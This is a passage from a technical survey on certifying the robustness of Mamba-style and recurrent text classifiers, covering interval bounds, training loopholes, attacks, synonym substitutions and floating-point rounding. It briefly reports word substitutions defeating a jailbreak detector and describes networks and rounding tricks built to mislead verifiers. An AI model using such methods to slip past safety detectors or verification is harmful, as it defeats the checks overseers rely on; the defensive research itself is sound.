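The proof depends on how the decay responds to the timescale. If $\tilde a_t$ is the perturbed decay, then

$$|a_t - \tilde a_t| \le (e^\rho - 1)(1 - a_t).$$

A cell that puts little weight on its new target can therefore change its decay only slightly. The perturbed state and target are at most $2M$ apart, so the gap $d_t$ between the runs satisfies

$$d_t \le a_t d_{t-1} + (1 - a_t)E.$$

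The right-hand side is a weighted average of the previous gap and $E$. Since the gap starts at 0, it cannot exceed $E$ at any step.

With $M = 1$, $\eta = 0$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the bound is about 0.210. Humphries and Midgley also construct pairs of runs whose gap comes arbitrarily close to $\eta + 2M\tanh(\rho/2)$, which is about 0.100 here. So for small changes in the timescale, any bound that uses only $M$, $\eta$ and $\rho$ must be at least about half of theirs. When $\rho$ is at least $\log 2$ (about 0.69), the bound adds nothing, because the limits on the two states already keep them within $2M + \eta$ of each other.

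An earlier analysis, *A Control-Theoretic View of Mamba on Stability and Robustness* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), gives a bound that grows linearly with sequence length. It measures the change in timescale as a difference instead of a ratio, so its limit on each step's error does not shrink when the cell gives its new target little weight. For example, if $\lambda\Delta_t$ can change by 0.01 at every step and $M = 1$, each step can add up to 0.02 to the bound. After 1,000 steps the bound can reach 20, although two states between −1 and 1 can differ by at most 2.

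The growth stops if the timescale has a positive minimum, or *floor*, because old errors then fade at a guaranteed rate. But when the floor is small, the resulting limit is roughly inversely proportional to it, and the function Mamba uses to compute its timescale can return values arbitrarily close to 0. In one trained model, the smallest floor that Humphries and Midgley could certify was about $10^{-21}$.

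They compared the two approaches on small models trained on one day of stock market orders. When they restricted the timescale to between 0.001 and 0.1, the subtraction-based bound was tighter than theirs for at most the first 8 steps. Without the floor, it was about 540 times as large as theirs at 5,000 steps. With the floor, it levelled off at 22 to 23 times theirs. With Mamba's usual timescale function, the subtraction-based bound was larger than theirs at every length and about 20,000 times as large at 5,000 steps.

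The bounds for a whole Mamba block hold at every length, but they are very loose, at more than 100,000 times the changes that attacks produced. They limit how much one block's output can change, so they do not yet certify a label. The theorem also requires real-valued decays, which excludes the rotating states of Mamba-3. Extending it to the released Mamba code, which computes the injection slightly differently, requires an upper limit on the timescale.

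### How training on finite inputs can hide slow channels

The weight $1 - a_t$ that keeps a Mamba cell's error bounded also creates a loophole in training. In Mamba and minGRU-type layers, a channel that forgets slowly also takes in new information slowly. If its interval eventually settles at half-width $q$ and its coefficients stay the same, its half-width after $n$ words is about

$$q\left(1 - a_{hi}^n\right).$$

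A channel's time constant is roughly $1/(1 - a_{hi})$ words. Over a 512-word review, the half-width reaches about 63% of its final value if the time constant is 512 words, and about 1% if it is 50,000 words.

Training on interval bounds penalises width only over the training texts, so it can lower the penalty by slowing a channel down without making the channel less sensitive. The remaining width appears when the deployed model reads a longer text. Training cannot lower the penalty this way in this study's S4D-type layer, because the layer's injection does not shrink with $1 - a$.

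Xie and Alanwar found this pattern by training models on reviews of at most 512 words, then placing neutral text before the reviews and allowing certain word substitutions throughout. In the last column, one 1,024-word passage of neutral text repeats endlessly.

| Layer | Certified, review alone | Certified after 4,096 neutral words | Certified in the infinite limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 47.6% | 18.0% | 3.8% |
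| minGRU-type | 52.3% | 22.7% | 1.5% |
| S4D-type | 42.5% | 39.9% | 39.8% |

All three had low accuracy on unperturbed reviews, between 61.7% and 67.6% on average, and two of the nine trained models gave nearly every review the same label. To find the cause of the lost certificates, the researchers gave every channel slower than 512 words the width it would have after one 1,024-word passage. Among reviews that the model still classified correctly in the infinite limit, this restored 92% of Mamba's lost certificates and 71% of those lost by the minGRU-type layer. In the other losses, the neutral text itself changed the label, so slow channels do not explain them.

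Training on longer inputs does not close the loophole. In a separate test on byte-level Mamba models, Xie and Alanwar extended the penalty to a million repeats of a 256-byte passage. Even so, only 1.0%, 27.3% and 22.3% of reviews were certified in the infinite limit, compared with 66–71% for the review alone. Some channels had time constants above $10^{14}$ bytes, far beyond the 256 million bytes that the penalty covered. The perturbation radius was too small to represent a threat, so the test is evidence only about the training method.

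### Training for every number of repeats

The remedy is to penalize either the final width or a bound that covers every number of repeats at once. These give different guarantees, because a certificate for the infinite limit does not cover any finite number of repeats. The state may take quite different values on its way to the limit.

The second kind of bound uses the limited range of the interval's centre. After $k$ repeats of a passage, starting from 0, the centre is $(1 - \pi^k)c^*$, where $c^*$ is its final value and $\pi$, a number between 0 and 1, is the product of the central decays over the passage. The centre therefore always lies between 0 and $c^*$. An interval covering this range, with enough width added at both ends, contains the state after any number of repeats. Computing this interval requires processing the passage a fixed number of times, regardless of how often the passage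 repeats.

Xie and Alanwar trained new models with this bound in the loss from the first step and capped every time constant at 512 words. The minGRU-type models classified 83.7% of unperturbed reviews correctly on average and certified 72.2% of reviews however many times one neutral passage was repeated, 2.8 percentage points less than they certified for the review alone. Their accuracy was within 0.3 points of that of models trained on the same schedule without the extra loss term. The bound also worked without the cap.

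Mamba did worse with the same bound and cap. It kept 99.0% of its certificates for every number of repeats, but its accuracy fell by 9.9 points on average, and two of the three trained models classified fewer than 78% of unperturbed reviews correctly. With only three models, the 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from a fall of 28.6 points to a gain of 8.8. A gentler training schedule alone preserved 78.5% of Mamba's certificates in the infinite limit, so the original schedule had caused part of the earlier collapse. Penalising the final width instead preserved at least 80% of the certificates in that limit for both kinds of model, and accuracy fell by only 1.1 points for minGRU and 2.2 for Mamba.

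The 72.2% figure covers only repeats of one known passage before the review, with the allowed word substitutions chosen separately in each copy, and not arbitrary text. The researchers also tried to certify reviews against every possible context made from a small vocabulary. When the context was a single neutral word repeated any number of times, they certified 75.7% of 200 reviews for the minGRU-type models and 85.5% for Mamba. With a vocabulary of 8 or 64 words, they certified none for either.

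## Tests by attack, word substitution and rounding error

When a method abstains, an attack can sometimes settle whether the label is stable. An *attack* is a search for an allowed perturbation that changes the label. If the search finds one, anyone can confirm that the input is not robust by running the classifier on the perturbed input. If the search fails, the input may be robust, or the search may have missed such a perturbation.

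### Bounding robust accuracy from both sides

Certificates and attacks together bracket robust accuracy:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \le \text{robust accuracy} \le \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

Accuracy under attack is the share of all test inputs that the classifier labels correctly both before and after the attack. Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack are guaranteed to bracket the true robust accuracy only if the attack stays within the perturbations that the certificate covers. An attack that makes larger changes can push accuracy below the certified figure without contradicting any certificate.

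For a linear recurrent classifier, a single gradient step finds the worst perturbation, so an attack and a certificate that uses the exact output range give the same worst-case output. In a nonlinear model, the gradient changes as the input changes, and a search can stall before it reaches the worst input.

Certification and attacks can leave a wide range of possible robust accuracy, as they did for the ordinarily trained models that Xie and Alanwar tested. At word level, these models classified 85.8–90.8% of unperturbed film reviews correctly. Under synonym substitution, interval bounds certified none of the reviews, and attacks lowered the upper limit only to about 50%, so the models' robust accuracy could be anywhere between 0% and about 50%. Tighter certificates would narrow this range from below and stronger attacks from above.

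Given enough time, a *complete* verifier returns either a certificate or a counterexample for every input, so it can close the gap between the share of inputs certified and the share that survive attack. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) describes one that handled an image classifier with more than 100,000 units. With a time limit, a complete verifier also leaves some inputs unresolved.

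Attacks and random tests can also expose mistakes in certification code. In one experiment, Xie and Alanwar checked each bound against 17 sampled inputs and found no violation in more than 80,000 checks per gated model. A simpler test is to set the perturbation radius to zero, where a lower bound on the margin must not exceed the margin itself. One mode of auto_LiRPA, a software library for linear bounds, failed this test 23 times.

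### A large gap between bound and attack

The ratio between a certified bound and the largest change that an attack finds is a product of two unknown factors:

$$\frac{\text{certified change}}{\text{change found}} = \frac{\text{certified change}}{\text{largest possible change}} \times \frac{\text{largest possible change}}{\text{change found}}.$$

The ratio of the bound to the change an attack finds depends on both how loose the bound is and how far the attack falls short. In the two-coordinate classifier worked by hand earlier, the boxes allow the score to change by 0.294 at $\delta = 0.1$. If a weak attack found a change of 0.031, the ratio would be about 9.5. The exact formula gives a largest possible change of 0.062, so the boxes are loose by a factor of about 4.7 and the attack finds half the possible change. Without the exact formula, the same ratio could come from an exact bound and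 a very weak attack, or from a very loose bound and an attack that finds the largest possible change.

Humphries and Midgley had this problem with their bounds for whole Mamba blocks. They ran gradient attacks on each block, using four windows of market data at each of four lengths between 10 and 5,000 steps. The certified change was 306,000 to 3.23 million times the largest change found. A loose bound or a weak attack could explain this gap. It could also arise because the bound covers every input the block could receive, and some other input may be far more sensitive than the windows they attacked.

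Humphries and Midgley also computed bounds around each attacked window, using the states the model reached there. For small perturbations, these local bounds were at most 12.7 times the change the attacks found. The attacks therefore came within a factor of 12.7 of the worst case near those windows, and weak attacks cannot explain the remaining factor of at least 24,000. They attribute most of the slack to taking the worst case over boxes that cover all inputs, but part of it could reflect real sensitivity at inputs they did not try.

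How loose a bound appears also depends on the method used to search for damaging perturbations. On one block, the certified change was 46.5 million times the largest change produced by random perturbations. This ratio was at least 14 times the one obtained with gradient attacks.

For a single Mamba cell, Humphries and Midgley constructed pairs of runs whose gap approaches a limit, and numerical searches found no gap above it. At lengths of 300 steps or more, even searches from random starting points came within 0.4% of that limit. This suggests that the limit is the true worst case, though a search cannot prove it.

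### What a radius means for text

The box of radius $\delta$ allows a small change to every embedding, whereas replacing one word makes a large change to one embedding and leaves the others unchanged. In the made-up classifier, "what a mess" has a score of 0.15 and keeps its label at every radius below about 0.086. Replacing "what" with a word whose embedding is 0.4 lower is outside the certificate, at more than four times the certified radius, but the label survives because the first word has weight 0.25 and the score falls by only 0.1. Replacing "mess" with a word whose embedding is only 0.2 lower, which is also outside the certificate, reduces the score to −0.05 and flips the label.

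For a linear recurrent classifier, we can check substitutions exactly without using a box. Let $S_t$ contain the original word at step $t$ and its allowed substitutes, let $e(w)$ be the embedding of word $w$, and let $g_k$ be the weight of the input $k$ steps before the end, as before. Substitutions at different positions have effects that simply add up, so the lowest possible score is

$$s_T + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \min_{w \in S_t}\, g_{T-t}\,\bigl(e(w) - u_t\bigr).$$

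If an attacker can replace at most $m$ words, we keep only the $m$ most negative terms. For a 64-word comment with eight substitutes per word, this calculation would take about 16,000 multiplications on Thapliyal's small classifier, fewer than classifying the comment once. The shortcut does not work for selective and gated models, because one substitution can change the effect of another.

To interpret the radii in the toxicity experiment, Thapliyal measured the distance between embeddings of related words as the largest difference in any coordinate. A radius of 0.0001 is well below the average distance between a word and a misspelling with one letter missing. A radius of 0.001 reaches only the closest synonyms, and one of 0.005 overlaps the general range of synonym distances. The penalised classifier's certified fraction of 59.2% therefore applies to changes smaller than a typical typo.

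Thapliyal calls this comparison a heuristic, partly because a substitution changes one position while the box allows changes at every position. But for word pairs whose embeddings lie within $\delta$ of each other in every coordinate, the guarantee is exact and covers any number of simultaneous swaps. The average distance does not show which pairs are this close.

In tests of Thapliyal's larger jailbreak detector, a gradient search over small embedding changes did not flip the classification of any of the 20 prompts. Word substitutions, which no certificate covers, did defeat the detector on direct prompts.

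### Boxes built from synonyms

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues introduced a better-targeted box in 2019. For each position in the text, they collected the embeddings of the original word and its allowed substitutes, then took the smallest and largest value in each coordinate. The box contains all these embeddings, so bounds computed from it cover every combination of substitutions at once. A 512-word review with eight substitutes per word has more than $10^{488}$ combinations.

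The half-width recursion already allows a different limit for each word and coordinate, but the centre recursion must use the centre of each synonym box instead of the original word's embedding. That embedding is usually off-centre in its box, so the unperturbed score is no longer the midpoint of the final interval.

A synonym box also contains points that correspond to no word. Suppose a word has the embedding $(0, 0)$ and its only substitute has $(1, 1)$. If the score subtracts the second coordinate from the first, both words contribute 0. The box also contains $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, so interval arithmetic returns $[-1, 1]$. The exact sum above uses only the embeddings of actual words, so it returns 0.

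Xie and Alanwar allow up to eight substitutes per word, chosen from nearby *counter-fitted* embeddings. Counter-fitting moves the embeddings of synonyms closer together and those of antonyms further apart. Without it, antonyms can have similar embeddings because they often appear in similar contexts. A certificate for a film review that covered swapping "good" for "bad" would certify the wrong behaviour.

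The guarantee applies only to the listed substitutes. Bouri and Saoud (2025) object in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* that an attacker doesn't have to use the defender's list.

### Growth bounds

Bouri and Saoud limit the model's sensitivity directly instead of propagating boxes during training. They define a *growth bound matrix* $M$ for a function $F$, whose entry $M_{ij}$ is at least as large as the absolute derivative of output $i$ with respect to input $j$ everywhere in the input region. If the inputs change by $\Delta_j$, then output $i$ changes by at most

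$$\sum_j M_{ij}\,|\Delta_j|.$$

If the final score of a linear recurrent classifier is treated as a function of all its inputs, the smallest such matrix contains the absolute weights $|g_k|$, and the bound gives the exact output range.

However, Bouri and Saoud apply the idea to only a single step of their state-space model. In the notation used here, their matrix contains $|CB + D|$ for the current word and $|CA|$ for the previous state, and training adds the sum of its entries to the loss. The weight of a word $k$ steps back is $(CA)(A^{k-1}B)$. The penalty reduces the first factor but does not limit the second, which is the word's effect on the previous state. Certifying a whole text would require bounding the state at every step.

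An appendix also contains a mistake that would matter when using the method for certificates. It states that the largest entry of $M$ limits how much the output can change when every input moves by at most one unit. For $F = x_1 + x_2$, both entries of $M$ are 1, but raising both inputs by 1 raises the output by 2. The correct limit is the largest row sum.

The paper's experiments measure accuracy under attack. The results below are for a bidirectional LSTM, which reads each text in both directions, tested on film reviews.

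| Training method | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under three substitution attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.2–1.6% |
| Interval bounds | 77.6% | 67.5–67.8% |
| Growth-bound penalty | 89.6% | 76.8–84.3% |

The growth-bound penalty did better than interval training on both measures and took 25 seconds per pass through the training data instead of nearly five minutes. Bouri and Saoud call the 84.3% "certified robust accuracy", but it is the accuracy under one particular attack. If all three attacks use the same allowed substitutions, the 76.8% accuracy under another attack rules out a certified accuracy of 84.3%.

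The state-space model was harder to protect. With the penalty, it classified 49.4%, 42.6% and 52.6% of reviews correctly under three attacks, compared with 88.1% of unperturbed reviews for the ordinarily trained version.

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add a penalty on second derivatives, which measure how quickly the model's sensitivity changes. Their bound on the change in output $i$ is

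$$\sum_j M_{ij}|\Delta_j| + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}|\Delta_j||\Delta_k|,$$

where $T_{ijk}$ limits the corresponding second derivative. They describe the resulting certificates as tighter, but the first sum is already a valid bound because $M$ limits the first derivatives over the whole region. Adding a second sum without negative terms can only loosen it. A second-order bound could be tighter if its first sum used the derivatives at the original input instead of their maximum. For a linear classifier the second derivatives are zero, and the paper acknowledges that the new penalty then has no effect.

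The reported improvement also depends on which texts the percentages cover. The 2026 paper computes accuracy under attack only over texts that the model classified correctly before the attack. The 2025 figures, which it copies into the same table, appear to cover all sampled texts. For the attack behind the main results, multiplying the 2026 figures by the model's accuracy without attack makes them roughly comparable to the 2025 figures.

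| Model and data | 2025 method, under attack | 2026 method, as printed | 2026 method, share of all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional LSTM, film reviews | 84.3% | 92.4% | 81.7% |
| Convolutional network, film reviews | 84.3% | 92.3% | 73.3% |
| Bidirectional LSTM, question topics | 68.6% | 89.8% | 59.6% |
| Convolutional network, question topics | 67.3% | 90.7% | 57.4% |

On this reading, the newer method does worse in every row. The paper presents 90.7% as the certified robust accuracy of a model that classified only 63.3% of unattacked texts correctly.

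### Insertions and deletions

The box of radius $\delta$, synonym boxes and both growth-bound methods all assume that the text keeps its length. Deleting "a" from "what a mess" raises the weight of "what" from 0.25 to 0.5 and the score from 0.15 to 0.4, although the remaining embeddings are unchanged. Bouri and colleagues leave deletions to future work.

For a small classifier, a developer can try every one-word edit. A 63-word comment has 63 one-word deletions, and a vocabulary of 3,000 words gives 192,000 one-word insertions. Running Thapliyal's classifier on all of them would take about 4 billion multiplications, which is feasible for an occasional check. Allowing two insertions would multiply the number of texts by roughly 100,000. Bouri and Saoud mention an earlier method, ARC, that propagates boxes through programmed changes to a text, but they report that its performance drops sharply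 beyond two word substitutions.

### How rounding can invalidate a certificate

Rounding can make the certification program compute a lower bound that is too high, and it can separately make the deployed classifier compute a different score from the one in the proof. The common 32-bit floating-point format keeps about 7 significant decimal digits, and the 64-bit format keeps about 16.

Suppose a program reports that a toxic comment's score is always at least $10^{-9}$. A standard result limits the error in a sum of $n$ products to

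$$\frac{n\epsilon}{1 - n\epsilon}$$

times the sum of their absolute values, where $\epsilon$ is the largest relative error of one operation. In 32-bit arithmetic, $\epsilon$ is about $6 \times 10^{-8}$. Each coordinate of $Bu_t$ in Thapliyal's classifier is a sum of 32 products. If their absolute values add up to 1, the error can be almost $2 \times 10^{-6}$, about 2,000 times the reported lower bound. The true lower bound may then be negative. Even if it is exactly $10^{-9}$, the deployed classifier may round a positive score down past 0.

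We can treat the deployed classifier's rounding as another perturbation. If a vector $\eta$ limits the rounding error in each state coordinate during one update, the half-width recursion becomes

$$w_t = |A|\,w_{t-1} + \delta|B|\mathbf{1} + \eta,$$

and the induction proof works as before. The final score needs a similar allowance. Suppose each entry of $\eta$ is $10^{-6}$ and each row of $B$ has absolute entries that add up to 1. At $\delta = 10^{-4}$, the perturbation adds 100 times as much width per step as rounding does. At the radius of $10^{-8}$ that Xie and Alanwar used in many tests, rounding of this size would add 100 times as much as the perturbation, so they ran those tests in 64-bit arithmetic.

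Rounding errors rarely matter for a comment with a wide margin, but an attacker can look for inputs without one. Jia and Rinard (2020) did this with a complete verifier for image classifiers in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They adjusted each image's brightness until the verifier only just certified it, used the verifier to find a nearly misclassified image within the allowed changes, and then made tiny random changes to that image. They tested 32 images from each of two data sets on five implementations of the same calculations. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an allowed image that the implementation misclassified, although the verifier had certified that none existed.

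Looser bounds gave some protection. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original images of handwritten digits but none of the versions with adjusted brightness, so this attack found no false certificates. When Jia and Rinard could also choose the network's weights, they produced false CROWN certificates too. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues likewise designed networks that use rounding to mislead a complete verifier.

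A common precaution against rounding error is to verify a slightly larger radius than necessary or to require a minimum margin. Jia and Rinard warn that neither gives a guarantee by itself, because a designer can scale a network's scores to make rounding errors as large as they want. The extra radius or margin has to be based on a proven bound on the error.

### Rounding outward

Interval programs can keep rounding error from invalidating their bounds by rounding every lower end down and every upper end up, which is called *outward rounding*. For example, if a program keeps three decimal places and the exact lower end is 0.3396, ordinary rounding gives 0.340, which is too high, while outward rounding gives 0.339. The interval becomes slightly wider at each operation but always contains the exact result.

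*A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) applies this approach to models of decisions with random outcomes. It includes a computer-checked proof, covering the executable program, that rounding in the safe direction preserves soundness. The program was competitive with hand-optimised, unverified versions.

Volkova and colleagues' method for digital filters can compute the peak gain needed for a linear classifier's exact range, to within a chosen error. If the computed gain is $G$ and its error is at most $\kappa$, a half-width of $\delta(G + \kappa)$ is safe for inputs of any length. The program must still allow for rounding in the unperturbed score.

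Xie and Alanwar first computed their certificates in 64-bit arithmetic without outward rounding, then checked most of them with a separate program that moves the result of each basic operation outward to the next representable number. For functions such as exponentials and square roots, the program moves the result outward by four representable numbers, which is enough if the software library's error is at most two units in the last digit. They tested each function on more than 10 million arguments and found errors of at most about one unit, but they did not prove the two-unit limit.

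The check removed no certificates in either of the two runs. In the larger run, which had 208,020 certificates, the lower bounds on the margins barely changed. If the assumption about the library holds, rounding was therefore not a serious source of false certificates in these models.

However, the check did not cover several results described earlier, including the disk certificates for rotating states, the zonotope radii, the comparison with CROWN and the memory experiments. It also left out the box certificates for LSTM and GRU models, because none of them would have held under outward rounding. At the growth rate given earlier for one GRU layer, a rounding error of $10^{-16}$ would reach 1 after about 47 words, and the test sequences contained about 1,460 unperturbed words. Humphries and Midgley did not use outward rounding either.

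### The program that users run

Correctly rounded bounds can still describe a different calculation from the one in use. Xie and Alanwar's certificates apply to a network that calculates with exact real numbers and do not cover the 32-bit version that a developer might deploy. In one Mamba model, 11% of the first layer's decays rounded to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. A channel with a decay of 1 keeps all of its previous state at that step, but the theory requires every decay to be below 1.

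*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that bounding the exact output does not guarantee a bound on the output computed in deployment. One reason is that computers can add the same numbers in different orders. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001. Subtracting first gives 1, the exact answer. An interval that contains the exact answer may therefore exclude the deployed program's output.

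Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the calculations and change their behaviour in response. These networks misled every verifier the researchers tested. Such deliberate manipulation matters most when someone certifies a network from an untrusted supplier, but ordinary hardware or software changes can also alter the order of operations.

Rounding can also remove properties of a network's functions that interval methods rely on. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a replacement for the sigmoid that never decreases in exact arithmetic but sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic. Bounds computed only from the two ends of an interval can then miss values the function takes in between. Tools that analyse the program's actual code could account for this, but they do not yet scale well to large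 networks. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses rounding error for certificates based on a limit on the model's overall sensitivity.

Jia and Rinard recommend stating which implementations a verifier's results cover. They also suggest restricting weights and intermediate values to fixed grids so that a program can remove rounding errors. If every exact result is a multiple of 0.01 and the error is below 0.005, rounding to the nearest multiple of 0.01 recovers the exact result. A recurrent classifier would also have to round its state back to the grid at every step, which adds a slight nonlinearity. Interval propagation can handle this because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so the rounded ends of an interval are still valid bounds.
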